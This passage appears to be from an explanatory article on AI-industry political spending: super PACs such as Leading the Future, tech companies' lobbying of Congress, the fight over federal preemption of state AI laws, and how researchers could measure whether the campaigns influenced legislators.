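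Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the spending, told NPR that a main purpose of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates. If she is right, Bores's defeat could benefit Leading the Future even if its advertisements did not cause it, as long as other politicians think they did.

Companies can also lobby legislators directly, without having to persuade voters. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. That total covers all their lobbying of Congress, only part of which concerned AI rules.

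Stopping a federal law is generally easier than passing one. A bill has to get through both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the 100-seat Senate. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed this out to supporters of regulation after the election. But his group faces the same obstacle, because it wants Congress to override state laws. If Congress does nothing, the industry avoids new federal rules but remains subject to state laws in California and New York.

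Donors also cannot count on the candidates they support. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids". Byron Donalds, whom the network helped in the race for governor of Florida, supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his primary for the state senate after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. Politicians who quietly gave way would be less likely to make the news, so these cases do not show how common such defiance is.

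Public opinion may also limit what donors can get. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. Weigel reports that every Democratic senator and all but one Republican voted against a federal ban on state AI laws, but that the proposal was back under discussion by November 2025. Lobbyists may have more success with the wording of a little-read exemption than with a public vote like that one, which attracts attention.

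Researchers could test whether the campaigns influenced legislators by comparing the bills, amendments and votes of legislators the networks threatened or supported with those of similar legislators they left alone. They should also look at records from before August 2025, since donors tend to choose politicians who already agree with them. Votes alone would miss some of the effect, because a legislator who fears being targeted as Bores was may never introduce a bill. Interviews with staff and drafts of abandoned bills could reveal some of these cases.
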